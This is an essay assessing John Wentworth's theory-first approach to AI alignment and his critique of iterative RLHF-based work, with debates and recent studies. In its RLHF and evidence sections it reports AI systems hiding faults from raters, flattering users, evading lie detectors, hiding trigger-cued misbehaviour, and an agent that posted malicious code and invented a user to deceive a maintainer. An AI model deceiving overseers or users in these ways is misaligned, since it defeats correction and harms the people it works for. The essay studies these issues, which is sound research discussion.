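# John Wentworth's case for foundational theory and against iterative empirical alignment

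## Wentworth's plan and his argument for theory first

John Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users want. He used to be a data scientist at a startup, and now works mostly with David Lorell and publishes his work mainly as essays on the forum LessWrong. His central claim is that researchers don't yet understand goals and minds well enough to tell whether their experiments bring them any closer to a safe advanced AI, and that they should develop that understanding first.

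Most alignment work instead follows an iterative design loop, in which developers build a model, see what goes wrong, fix it and repeat. A common fix is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Wentworth thinks RLHF also rewards a model for hiding its mistakes. He has more hope for interpretability, the study of what a trained network represents and computes internally, though he thinks its practitioners lack a theory of what to look for.

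### The plan from 2021 to 2025

Around the end of each year, Wentworth writes a post about his plan for solving alignment. *The Plan* (2021) proposed to sort out the "fundamental confusions about agency", then build an AI that learns human values and optimises for them. Agency here means whatever makes something act towards goals, whether it is a bacterium, a market or a neural network. By confusion he means that researchers do not know which questions matter, which approximations hold, what they can safely ignore or how to split the problem into parts. Engineers who launch satellites know these things about their own work and can expect them to hold for the next mission. In alignment, he points out, nobody can say whether an *E. coli* bacterium has a goal, or what it means for one agent to try to help another that pictures the world differently.

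Wentworth began with abstraction, the way a mind compresses the world into concepts such as "tree". The AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) presents his whole programme as an attempt to understand agency by studying abstraction. The programme relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds in the same environment come to use nearly the same high-level concepts. If that is right, a person could hope to find an AI's concept of a tree inside the network and recognise it.

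In 2022, after reading recent essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Wentworth came to think that the first alignment target for early advanced AI should perhaps be corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, before anyone tries to give it human values outright. By *The Plan − 2023 Version* he had stopped choosing the target in advance. The plan was now to understand abstraction, use that understanding to develop interpretability methods that keep working on new systems, and look through the AI's own concepts for a good target. The last step was to "retarget the search" by finding the AI's internal planning process and pointing it at that target.

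*The Plan − 2024 Update* is gloomier. Wentworth and Lorell had spent three to four months on an image editor that would let a user change concepts inside an image-generating network, for example to move one person's head. It did not work very well, and Wentworth calls the project "a pretty major mistake" because they learned little from the failure. He had also largely given up hope that alignment researchers would soon settle on shared questions and methods. He now put the odds of a good outcome below half, down from better than even in 2021, and he and Lorell expected to do more of the work themselves.

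*The Plan − 2025 Update* keeps the plan's steps, but the daily work has changed. Much of the work in 2023 and 2024 was on natural latents. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proved that these are conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Wentworth and Lorell regard this as a result to build on and are looking for the next one. Part of their search is in physics, where they ask which facts about a system any observer would need to predict it (for a gas, its energy, volume and number of particles). They also study trained networks, asking how patterns in the data end up represented inside.

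Wentworth's research agenda survived a change of target because he had designed it to. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), he imagines someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier. Nobody knows the steps, and the existing theories do not work. He argues that the person should get fast at building prototypes from odd materials, find ways to see the fields and charges inside them, and track down the variables behind every strange result, instead of committing to one design. This work would help on almost any route to an amplifier. On the route that was actually taken, it might have drawn attention to high-purity silicon and the surfaces between materials, both of which proved decisive. Wentworth calls such subproblems robust bottlenecks. He reasons that whatever blocks every route one can think of probably also blocks the routes one has not thought of,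 including the one eventually taken. As evidence that abstraction is a robust bottleneck, he notes that two other alignment theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived at similar problems from their own agendas.

Wentworth calls abstraction the most robust bottleneck for plans that are "not-otherwise-doomed", and he has already counted feedback training and plain iteration among the doomed. A researcher who expects one of those to succeed has a plan that does not depend on understanding abstraction. So Wentworth cannot settle the dispute with empirical researchers by appealing to robust bottlenecks unless he separately shows that their plans fail.

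### The argument from engineering

In the best known of those arguments, Wentworth compares iterative alignment research to improving a glider. Engineers can measurably extend a glider's range year after year without getting any closer to reaching the Moon. He accepts that alignment researchers can devise proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they want, and that models will improve on them, but he doubts that this improvement brings researchers closer to solving alignment.

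Wentworth uses a second analogy to describe what to do instead. Suppose engineers in 1600 want a mile-high tower as soon as possible. They would get there faster by experimenting with materials and working out how beams and columns carry a load than by building ever taller towers. Galileo was studying how beams and columns carry a load at the time, and was making both progress and mistakes. The engineers would put up the tower itself only near the end.

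Wentworth's analogies rest on the claim that successful engineering fields have a foundational theory. Mechanical engineers have Newton's mechanics, electrical engineers have Maxwell's equations and the circuit laws, and chemical engineers have the periodic table. With such a theory, an engineer can test one beam or resistor alone and calculate how an assembly of many will behave, which is why a new kind of bridge can stand up the first time. Getting it right the first time matters more than usual if an advanced AI might leave no second chance. For agents, the available theory is mainly probability and expected utility, and Wentworth thinks it has many gaps. He makes an exception for software, which people seldom get right on the first try even though it has its own theory, and he thinks AI resembles software, "but even more so".

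Wentworth wants theory that applies beyond the cases already tested. For example, organisms and trained networks tend to divide into partly separate components, a tendency called modularity. A researcher could train many networks, score each one for modularity and fit a curve to the scores, but the curve would work only until someone trained a new kind of network. If the researcher could explain *why* modularity arises, they could also predict when it wouldn't.

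Wentworth supports building things to learn from them, but he objects to iterating on the height of the tower when one could be iterating on the steel. He calls engineering one of the major drivers of science, and notes that failed attempts to build amplifiers produced the first decent understanding of semiconductors. He and Lorell try out their ideas on toy systems such as the Game of Life and simple models of magnets. Some years ago he tested a method for finding an agent's model of the world inside a physical system, using equations that describe how *E. coli* steers by chemical signals. The answers were wildly unstable, and he concluded that his definition of an agent had left something out.

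Theorists can go wrong too, and with less warning. At the end of 2022, Wentworth reported that his theory was advancing faster than he had expected and its application more slowly, a pattern he said can mean that a theory is drifting away from reality. The image editor failed a little over a year later. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* accuses him of basing a general theory of abstraction on a few examples when he should be building it slowly from many observations. Francis Bacon found the same fault in the Aristotelians.

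Useful inventions have also sometimes come before the theory that explains them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before Sadi Carnot analysed them in 1824, and Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine worked although nobody knew what a virus was. Wentworth draws a different lesson from Jenner's trial. He points out that it produced one vaccine, and that almost a century passed before Louis Pasteur, who was watching bacteria through a microscope, made the next and then several more in quick succession. This is a fair point about generalisation, but Jenner's one vaccine was still well worth having.

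Modern AI is a harder case for Wentworth. At the end of 2025 he wrote that brute-force iteration typically does not work well unless theory has first narrowed the search. But deep learning engineers had long been working without such a theory, choosing architectures, data and scale largely by trying them and keeping whatever lowered the error. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory "is emerging", and sketches a future "learning mechanics" whose first-principles calculations would closely predict what happens in training.

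Wentworth's account of this history in *The Plan − 2023 Version* is that AI researchers first wrote concepts into their programs by hand, and failed because they picked the concepts instead of discovering them. Brute-force optimisation, he says, then let networks discover good concepts for themselves, but in a form people cannot read. This is plausible, and it narrows his claim a good deal. Iteration can work without theory when every trial returns a score that tracks the goal. If the goal is prediction, a language model's error in predicting the next word is such a score. His argument depends on whether alignment has a comparable score, and the glider analogy assumes that it has none. An empirical researcher can answer that a model caught lying about its work during a test has a real fault, and that removing the fault is real progress.

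### The argument from measurement

Wentworth replies that people usually misread such tests. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022), he recalls working at a startup that ran A/B tests on its sign-up pages, showing visitors different versions and comparing how many clicked through. Now and then a change moved the rate by 10% or so. One week, while looking into an oddity in the daily numbers, he found in the server logs that pages took several seconds to load whenever traffic surged. He writes that a delay of 300 milliseconds cut click-through by 30%, and delays of seconds cut it by over 80%. He admits in a footnote that he invented these percentages and remembers only that the delays mattered far more than anything else the team had seen.

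The discovery changed what the earlier tests meant. Swapping two screens, for instance, had hidden the wait by putting an extra screen before the slow one, but the team had thought visitors cared more about the content of one screen than the other. The team had also got the statistics wrong by treating visitors as independent, when a single surge affected many of them at once.

This and similar experiences led him to what he calls the First Law of Experiment Design, which is that an experiment does not measure what the experimenter believes it measures. He adds the corollary that experimenters who understand a system well enough to be sure what they are measuring can usually predict the result too, so they learn nothing from it. His Second Law is that if you measure enough different things, you might figure out what you are actually measuring. He therefore distrusts experiments that answer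 one yes/no question. An example from AI is the test of whether a network trained to reach a coin at the end of a game level still goes to the coin when it is placed elsewhere. Neither a yes nor a no shows what the network was following.

The First Law works well as a rule of thumb. Wentworth applies it to the abstract of a study of young poison frogs, which suggested that genes partly explain why siblings are similarly active. He guesses that the researchers did not measure genes. The full paper covers 17 frogs of a species whose fathers carry their tadpoles to small pools in plants, so siblings may be similarly active because they shared an upbringing.

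Taken literally, though, the law rules out too much. It would discredit the server logs as well as the A/B tests, because a surge in traffic may bring different visitors, perhaps from an advertisement, who would have left anyway. Assigning visitors at random balances causes between the groups on average, including the unknown causes that Wentworth writes experimenters cannot control for. With sound statistics, a randomised test of the two screens therefore does measure whether the new order brings more sign-ups. The team explained the gain wrongly, and would also have wrongly predicted what the same change would do on faster servers. The corollary has a similar problem, since doctors know quite well what a large drug trial measures and are still surprised by the results.

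A weaker version of the argument holds. Experiments on a poorly understood system can show that something happened, but they seldom show why. This is still a problem for alignment, where tests are meant to predict how a model will behave in conditions nobody has tried.

The Second Law supports better experiments more directly than it supports theory. Wentworth illustrates it with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman about a researcher who wanted rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept returning to the door where the food had been before. The researcher repainted the doors, masked the smell and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He finally found that they were using the sound of the floor, and he stopped them by putting down a bed of sand. Each step in that story is a yes/no experiment with a good guess behind it,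 and he needed no theory of rats. Measuring more also produces more false findings because, as a reader points out in a review beneath the essay, some variables will always correlate by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, a hundred unrelated comparisons will produce about five false findings.

Wentworth concludes from the two laws that a lack of new instruments holds science back more often than a lack of individual experiments, and that interpretability tools are probably a major bottleneck in AI. His case for theory also needs the premise that nobody can build the right instrument without knowing what it should measure. He wants a "thermometer of abstraction", which would report the concepts present in a network or a simulated world. The comparison slightly weakens his argument, because people used thermometers long before they had thermodynamics, and the readings helped to produce the theory.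 He comes close to saying the same in *The Plan*, where he describes the device as an engineering goal that drives and grounds the theorising.

### True Names and the 2ε bound

*Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) retells the story of a Soviet nail factory whose planners rewarded it for the number of nails and got tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded weight instead, they got lumps of steel. This illustrates Goodhart's law, that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people optimise for it. A powerful AI would optimise much harder than a factory manager, so Wentworth looks for what he calls True Names, mathematical definitions that keep their intended meaning however hard an AI optimises for them.

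His example is a secure device that leaks a radio signal. The designers ensure that the signal has zero correlation with the data inside, but an adversary still recovers the data from subtler statistical patterns. If the signal had zero mutual information with the data, no adversary could have learned anything about the data from it. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent.

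A small case shows the gap between the two measures. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the device leak Y = X². The covariance, on which correlation depends, is

E[XY] − E[X]·E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 = 0.

So the device passes a test for zero correlation. But an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows the secret exactly, and one who sees Y = 1 knows that it is either −1 or 1. Before the leak the eavesdropper's uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Afterwards it is zero bits a third of the time and one bit two thirds of the time, which averages 0.667. The mutual information is the difference:

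I(X;Y) ≈ 1.585 − 0.667 ≈ 0.918 bits.

One can object that real devices never reach zero. Physical components always influence each other slightly, and no finite set of measurements can prove independence. Wentworth answers that approximation is harmless so long as it holds everywhere. Let u be the true goal and v a proxy that never differs from it by more than ε. Let a be the best option according to u, and b the best according to v. Then

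u(b) ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ u(a) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because u and v are close, and the middle step holds because b maximises v. Choosing by the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε. The nail count failed differently, because it was a reasonable guide among ordinary nails but no guide at all among thumbtacks. Wentworth concludes that the danger comes from proxies that fail badly somewhere, and that small errors everywhere are tolerable.

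The bound is correct, but its condition is hard to meet because it concerns the worst error over all options, while tests measure the typical error over the options somebody tried. For example, a proxy could be exactly right on all but one of a million options and 1,000 units too high on the last. Its average error would be only 0.001, but a strong optimiser may well choose the one bad option. To rely on the bound, a designer must know how the proxy behaves on untested options. The strongest point in the case for theory first is that a theory could provide this knowledge, while more tests of the same kind could not.

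The definitions Wentworth wants may not exist, since human values may not be a fairly clear idea in the way secrecy is. He allows for this when he speaks of a True Name for human values "insofar as such a thing exists", and he would settle for a True Name for corrigibility, or for a formula that points to people's values without spelling them out. His standard is also stricter than cryptography requires in practice. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break much everyday encryption, which protects people because no attacker has that much power.

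He also concedes that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Competitive markets and reputations produced decent nails before anyone had robust mathematical models of either. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. Wentworth won't count on the same luck with AI, for two reasons. People also got markets and ciphers wrong, repeatedly and sometimes disastrously, because it is hard to tell which parts of a working arrangement matter. And the AI failures he fears most look fine at first glance. The second reason is stronger, because buyers notice bad nails and makers could improve them by trial and error, while Wentworth expects training on human approval to remove that feedback.

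## Training on human feedback: why he expects test-and-fix to fail

Wentworth makes this case most fully in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), which opens by conceding that the iterative design loop works well in most technical fields. He thinks humanity probably survives if people can align AI the same way. He concludes that the futures in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones in which the loop fails, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should work on those.

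Most of Wentworth's readers already knew two ways the test-and-fix loop could fail. AI might improve so suddenly that developers get only one try at the system that matters, or an AI might behave well in tests to deceive its overseers. Wentworth takes both seriously, but he spends most of the essay on failures that could happen without either.

### How the loop breaks

The simplest failure is that problems become hidden. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages reach the dashboard. The developers stop writing code that reports errors, so the dashboard shows fewer of them while the software fails silently. Customers gain nothing, and over time they are probably worse off because nobody is finding the faults.

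RLHF has the same structure, because it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. This fixes some of the problems people notice, but it also favours behaviour that exploits the mistakes they regularly overlook. Wentworth's example is a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball by hovering in front of it. The network controlling the hand was weak and had no plan to deceive anyone. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) compares this kind of selection to camouflage, which spreads among prey because predators miss the animals that have it.

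Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it is the only alignment strategy he knows of that makes problems harder to see. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he adds that developers would do better to iterate on a predictive model that hasn't been trained on human approval. The robot hand example only partly supports his case, because the OpenAI researchers noticed the trick in their 2017 experiment and added lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

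One objection is that organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that the hidden problems often come out in a disaster, and that it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century means. His answer depends on whether people can recover from the first disaster. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made this explicit in a comment, and Wentworth agreed. Byrnes wrote that the real obstacle is irreversible catastrophe, and that a sudden jump in capability is only the extreme case, where developers get no practice attempts. Slower progress, he wrote, gives them some attempts, but they still face a deadline, and the problem changes as the AI becomes more capable.

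Developers can also fail to ask the right question. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator to power a house, and the design works as promised. The person never thinks to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have answered truthfully if asked, but more testing of the generator as a power supply would not have led the person to ask.

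Some harms appear too slowly for testing to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and Wentworth says that only a decades-long test on a large population could have shown the damage. But workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public health experts warned of the slower danger the following year. People had seen at least part of the problem but failed to fix it.

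The last failure matters most to Wentworth and comes from an earlier essay by Paul Christiano. If you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because you can't quickly measure whether you have succeeded. Similarly, a reduction in reported crime is easier to measure than a reduction in actual crime. Christiano expected people to cope for a while by noticing bad proxies and improving them, until the systems became too complex for human reasoning to follow. Wentworth concludes that alignment differs from ordinary engineering because working out what we want is a central part of the problem.

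### Alignment by default

Wentworth had already considered how feedback training might succeed. In *Alignment By Default* (2020) he asked whether developers could get an aligned AI without changing their approach. A network that predicts the world well has to predict people, so it may form a simple internal representation of human values, much as image networks form one of trees. He gave this about a 70% chance, relying on the natural abstraction hypothesis. Training on feedback might then make the AI pursue the values it already represents. He gave that step only 10–20%, which puts the chance of both at 7–14%. His overall estimate was roughly 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

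The second step is the difficult one because ratings record what raters approve of, and raters make predictable mistakes. Suppose they misjudge one answer in fifty, always in the same kind of case. Over 10,000 ratings, a model that has learned what is actually good will mispredict about 200, while one that has learned what raters approve of will mispredict none, so training favours the second model. With only 20 ratings, there is a two-in-three chance that none of them is mistaken, and then both models fit the ratings equally well.

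Wentworth's hopeful scenario depends on data good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how the raters err. He warns that such data may not exist. Collecting more ratings of the same quality doesn't help, although correcting the raters' mistakes would. Developers who try many training objectives and keep the AIs that seem to behave face the same problem, because they are selecting AIs that look aligned to them.

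These percentages are guesses, and other people guess differently. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* gives about 30%. Its writer had broadly agreed with the 10%, but raised the estimate because of recent advances in AI.

### The exchange with Richard Ngo

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called the 2022 argument "structurally invalid". He objected that it wrongly divides worlds into those where the test-and-fix loop works and those where it fails, which rules out in advance the possibility that RLHF could turn failure into success. In his view, RLHF partly fixes problems and partly hides them. He preferred to rate how well iteration works on a scale, with a threshold above which humanity survives. Research on RLHF moves us up the scale until it stops being useful, and the open question is whether we reach the threshold before then. Ngo tended to think we would, provided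 that developers don't overuse RLHF.

Wentworth replied that companies do this sort of iteration anyway. Customers complain, engineers file bug reports and firms hire testers. Developers then collect the bad cases and train the model to avoid them, because that is one of the few easy fixes they have. He argued that if such fixes are enough, humanity will survive even if no alignment researcher works on RLHF.

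Ngo thought this repeated the mistake. He said that in some worlds RLHF works only because people studied it well in advance, and in others it fails but the early failures lead to a better technique. Wentworth then admitted that he was making a substantive claim, that there are very few worlds where commercial iteration falls just short and a little extra research closes the gap. He said that would take "a really weird accident".

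Some invented numbers show how much depends on this claim. Put the difficulty of alignment on a scale, and suppose that commercial iteration solves it up to difficulty 10 and that research on RLHF raises the limit to 11. The research matters only if the difficulty falls between the two:

gain = P(10 < difficulty ≤ 11).

If every difficulty from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the gain is 1%. If the difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 14, the gain is 1/6, or about 17%. Wentworth's slogan, that we are unlikely to hit or miss by a little, makes sense for someone who has almost no idea how hard alignment is.

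In an exchange with Ngo, Wentworth put the chance that iteration fails for advanced AI close to 1. Ngo pointed out that this leaves little chance that it easily succeeds, and Wentworth agreed. He thinks iteration will almost certainly fail, but that if he is wrong, ordinary commercial iteration will almost certainly be enough.

Ngo's last objection was that near misses might still be the best target even if they made up 5% of worlds instead of 50%. With the same invented numbers, a 5% chance that the difficulty lies between 8 and 14 gives a gain of 0.05 × 1/6, or about 0.8%. Whether that is too little depends on what the same effort would achieve elsewhere. Wentworth said he distrusts any argument for doing slightly more of what everyone already does, since the remaining problems will be the ones for which that approach works badly. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it only helps locate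 the unsolved problems. A theorist still has to show that theory can solve more than 0.8% of them.

The history of RLHF also counts somewhat against the claim that companies will iterate without being asked. Christiano led its development at OpenAI while working on AI safety, and companies adopted it afterwards. They might well have found it anyway, since it makes models more useful to customers.

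Ngo also thought it odd to justify near certainty by quoting Christiano, who considered the danger dramatically smaller than Wentworth did.

### Making problems easier to iterate on

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, objects that people can partly choose whether they end up in a world where iteration works. Developers can contain early models while they study them. They can reserve some tests that they never train against, and stop the whole process if a model fails one. They can also scrutinise a model more strictly after each extra round of corrections, as statisticians demand stronger evidence after making many comparisons. Scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without trial and error, so Millidge thinks that making iteration safer offers better odds than trying to do without it.

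Wentworth accepts part of this. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he counts "turning un-iterables into iterables" as useful work, for instance by finding new ways to detect problems. Millidge's held-out tests would help especially with hidden faults, because training could not directly teach a model to pass them. They would help less with the fusion generator, because someone has to think of a test before holding it out.

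Max Harms, who proposes training AI for corrigibility alone, answered Wentworth in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines a roughly human-level AI that mostly accepts correction but has learned a slightly wrong idea of what correction requires. Interpretability researchers study it, security experts set traps for it, and it answers to one wise and cautious person. Harms agrees that the project would be reckless and would probably fail, but he disputes Wentworth's certainty that it would fail.

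Harms groups Wentworth's failures into three. He guesses a 25% chance of doom from a jump in capability, 50% from deception and hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about the goal. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 0.11.

This treats the three dangers as independent. If the care that prevents one also prevents the others, the chance of success could be as high as 30%.

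Harms expects an AI trained this way to search its own mind for schemes and report them. Wentworth replied that training can select for outputs that *sound* like the result of such a search, but not for the search itself. Today's models, like people, often produce an answer and then invent an explanation of how they reached it.

Harms compared this to teaching algebra, where a pupil who passes harder and harder tests with the teacher out of the room gives better and better evidence of understanding. Wentworth thinks such indirect evidence usually misleads in practice, because testers are wrong about what they are measuring. He thinks they would often do better to ignore it. His argument goes too far for algebra, since a pupil who keeps solving new kinds of equation has learned something. It is more persuasive about an AI's motives, because an AI that can recognise a test may behave well just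 for the test.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The experiment that seemed to support Wentworth most directly is now in dispute. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's programs and its answers to reading questions. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) traced much of this to bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to game. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. They do not deny that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

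Flattery is a better documented case. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it praised and agreed with almost everything. OpenAI thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed, and admitted it had not tested for flattery before release. So feedback training probably helped cause the fault, and OpenAI then caught it through ordinary commercial iteration, much as Wentworth had told Ngo would happen with faults users can see. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that most studies of flattery are observational and do not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the training algorithm.

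Whether training against a visible fault removes or hides it seems to depend on the method. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known problem that models trained to write insecure code also start to misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers tried several remedies and then repeated the standard questions with small cues from the original training, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

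Mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations only hid the fault from the standard test. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions, but with the cue it misbehaved in 25%. Correcting the model afterwards removed nearly all of the fault. After training on a further 10,000 helpful conversations, it misbehaved in 0.41% of answers with the cue, about ten times as often as without it. This second remedy is closer to what Wentworth describes, where developers see a fault and train it away.

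A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. In one test by Dubiński and colleagues, training data had led models to call themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in a particular format. After inoculation, most models almost never did so. But when the researchers put the training instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%, and for some models even an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character triggered the behaviour. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models. The researchers call their set-up small and artificial, and they found less hidden misbehaviour when models were trained on their own outputs, which is closer to how companies use the method.

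Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built the incentive to hide into the training itself. Their detector read a model's internal activity and flagged likely lies. In their scoring, a lie that the detector missed earned 2, a true answer earned 1 and a lie that it caught earned −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, lying earns on average

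2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p,

so it stops paying once the detector catches more than a third. A model that finds a kind of lie the detector always misses, however, still earns 2 every time.

Some of their models found such lies and deceived in over 85% of answers. Others became honest, either because the detector was accurate enough or because the training strongly penalised drifting from the original model. A method that learns from a fixed set of answers, and so explores less, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. The models were small and had already been through honesty training, which probably helped. Even so, the results count against the idea that training on a flawed signal must teach concealment. They also give developers specific things to adjust, but developers would need an independent way to check for lies to tell whether the adjustments had worked.

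Outside the laboratory, the test-and-fix loop has sometimes worked only after harm was done. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, responded when AI agents acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. The institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. These changes made the tests safer but did not change the models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help overseers catch misbehaving systems are weakening.

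Christiano has meanwhile become much more worried. In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longtime believer in gradual progress who now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. In November, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. One of his examples was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during an AISI test and then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it.

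Christiano now considers the risk high, so Ngo could no longer call him relaxed about it. Christiano's estimate is still below Wentworth's near certainty, and he announced in September that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to try to reduce the risk.

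## Interpretability: finding the concepts a network uses

If training can teach a model to hide its faults, developers need a way to look inside it. Wentworth's plan also requires looking inside, because developers have to find a concept in an AI before they can point the AI at it. He thinks interpretability researchers usually go wrong at the start, when they decide where in the network to look.

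### Choosing the units

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, and each input gives every neuron a numerical value, its activation. Researchers have looked for concepts in single neurons, in "directions" (weighted combinations of many neurons) and in simple components of the matrices that connect one layer to the next. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth objects that people picked these units because they are easy to measure. The units are often polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Wentworth reads this as a sign that researchers picked the wrong units. He writes, "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", meaning that the right way to divide up a network is a fact about the network that researchers have to discover.

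Wentworth suspects that apparent complexity often comes from a bad choice of description. Someone who tries to represent a network as a decision tree, for example, will need an enormous tree, and may wrongly conclude that the network itself is that complicated. Some people argue instead that the world is endlessly complicated, so any unit will have mixed meanings. Wentworth believed this as a student, and told a professor that nobody should expect to understand evolved organisms. A textbook by the biologist Uri Alon helped change his mind. Mutations can easily connect almost any gene regulator to any other, yet the wiring in real cells looks nothing like a random graph.

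Wentworth compares a good interpretability tool to a thermometer. A common proposal for automating interpretability is to have people study parts of a network and write down what each part does, then train a model to imitate their explanations. He compares this to asking people to stick their fingers in things and report how hot they feel, then training a network to reproduce the reports. A thermometer is better because it gives a number that everyone understands the same way and that predicts what happens next. If one object has a higher reading than another and the two touch, the first cools and the second warms. A comparable tool for networks would give a short, unambiguous reading for some part of a network that predicts behaviour across many situations. Wentworth thinks most of the value lies in noticing that such a pattern exists, and that automating the reading is the smaller part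 of the job.

Wentworth has good reason to distrust the existing tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases where standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. These appeared because the usual analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against stated alternatives. This would catch many false readings without a new theory of concepts. They also warn that the data may sometimes fit several explanations equally well, which is closer to Wentworth's worry.

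His diagnosis of the neuron, however, is now in doubt. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread them. Almost no neurons had made sense in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network they had studied. He retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately) had one main job, and another 7% had two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

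These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees a single job that branched out, but someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop might see two unrelated ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) describes a less subjective result from a second Goodfire post, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the big AI companies can tell whether the findings apply to models with unpublished designs.

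If Cammarata is right, Wentworth was correct to expect readable structure inside networks but too quick to dismiss neurons. Cammarata reached this view by building better tools, retraining networks and looking at a great many neurons, without a theory of abstraction.

### Gases, coins and natural latents

Wentworth's own theory starts with the world a network learns about. His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision made it ten times larger, an error in the twentieth decimal place would reach the first after about twenty collisions, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. Almost everything an observer knew about the molecules soon becomes useless, except for the total energy, the number of particles and the volume, which stay fixed. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth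 argues that this is true for a human, a superintelligence and an alien, however differently their minds work. The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea to concepts in general.

Extending the idea from gases to objects like trees is a big step. A tree keeps a lot of information about its past, for example in its rings and the places where branches broke off, and different observers may care about different parts of that information. Wentworth and Lorell therefore needed a broader definition, and natural latents are their attempt at one.

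Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and splits the record into two halves of 500. The halves carry information about each other, since anyone who sees 400 heads in the first half will expect about 400 in the second. A latent is a variable that is not directly observed but explains or summarises the observations, and the obvious latent here is the coin's bias. It is approximately natural because it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the halves are independent once the bias is known. The second is redundancy, which means that either half alone is enough to estimate the bias. For a nearly fair coin, 500 flips give an estimate with a standard error of about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022.

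Other summaries fail one of the conditions. Nobody can recover the result of the first flip from the second half of the record. The complete first half trivially makes the two halves independent, but nobody can recover it from the second half either.

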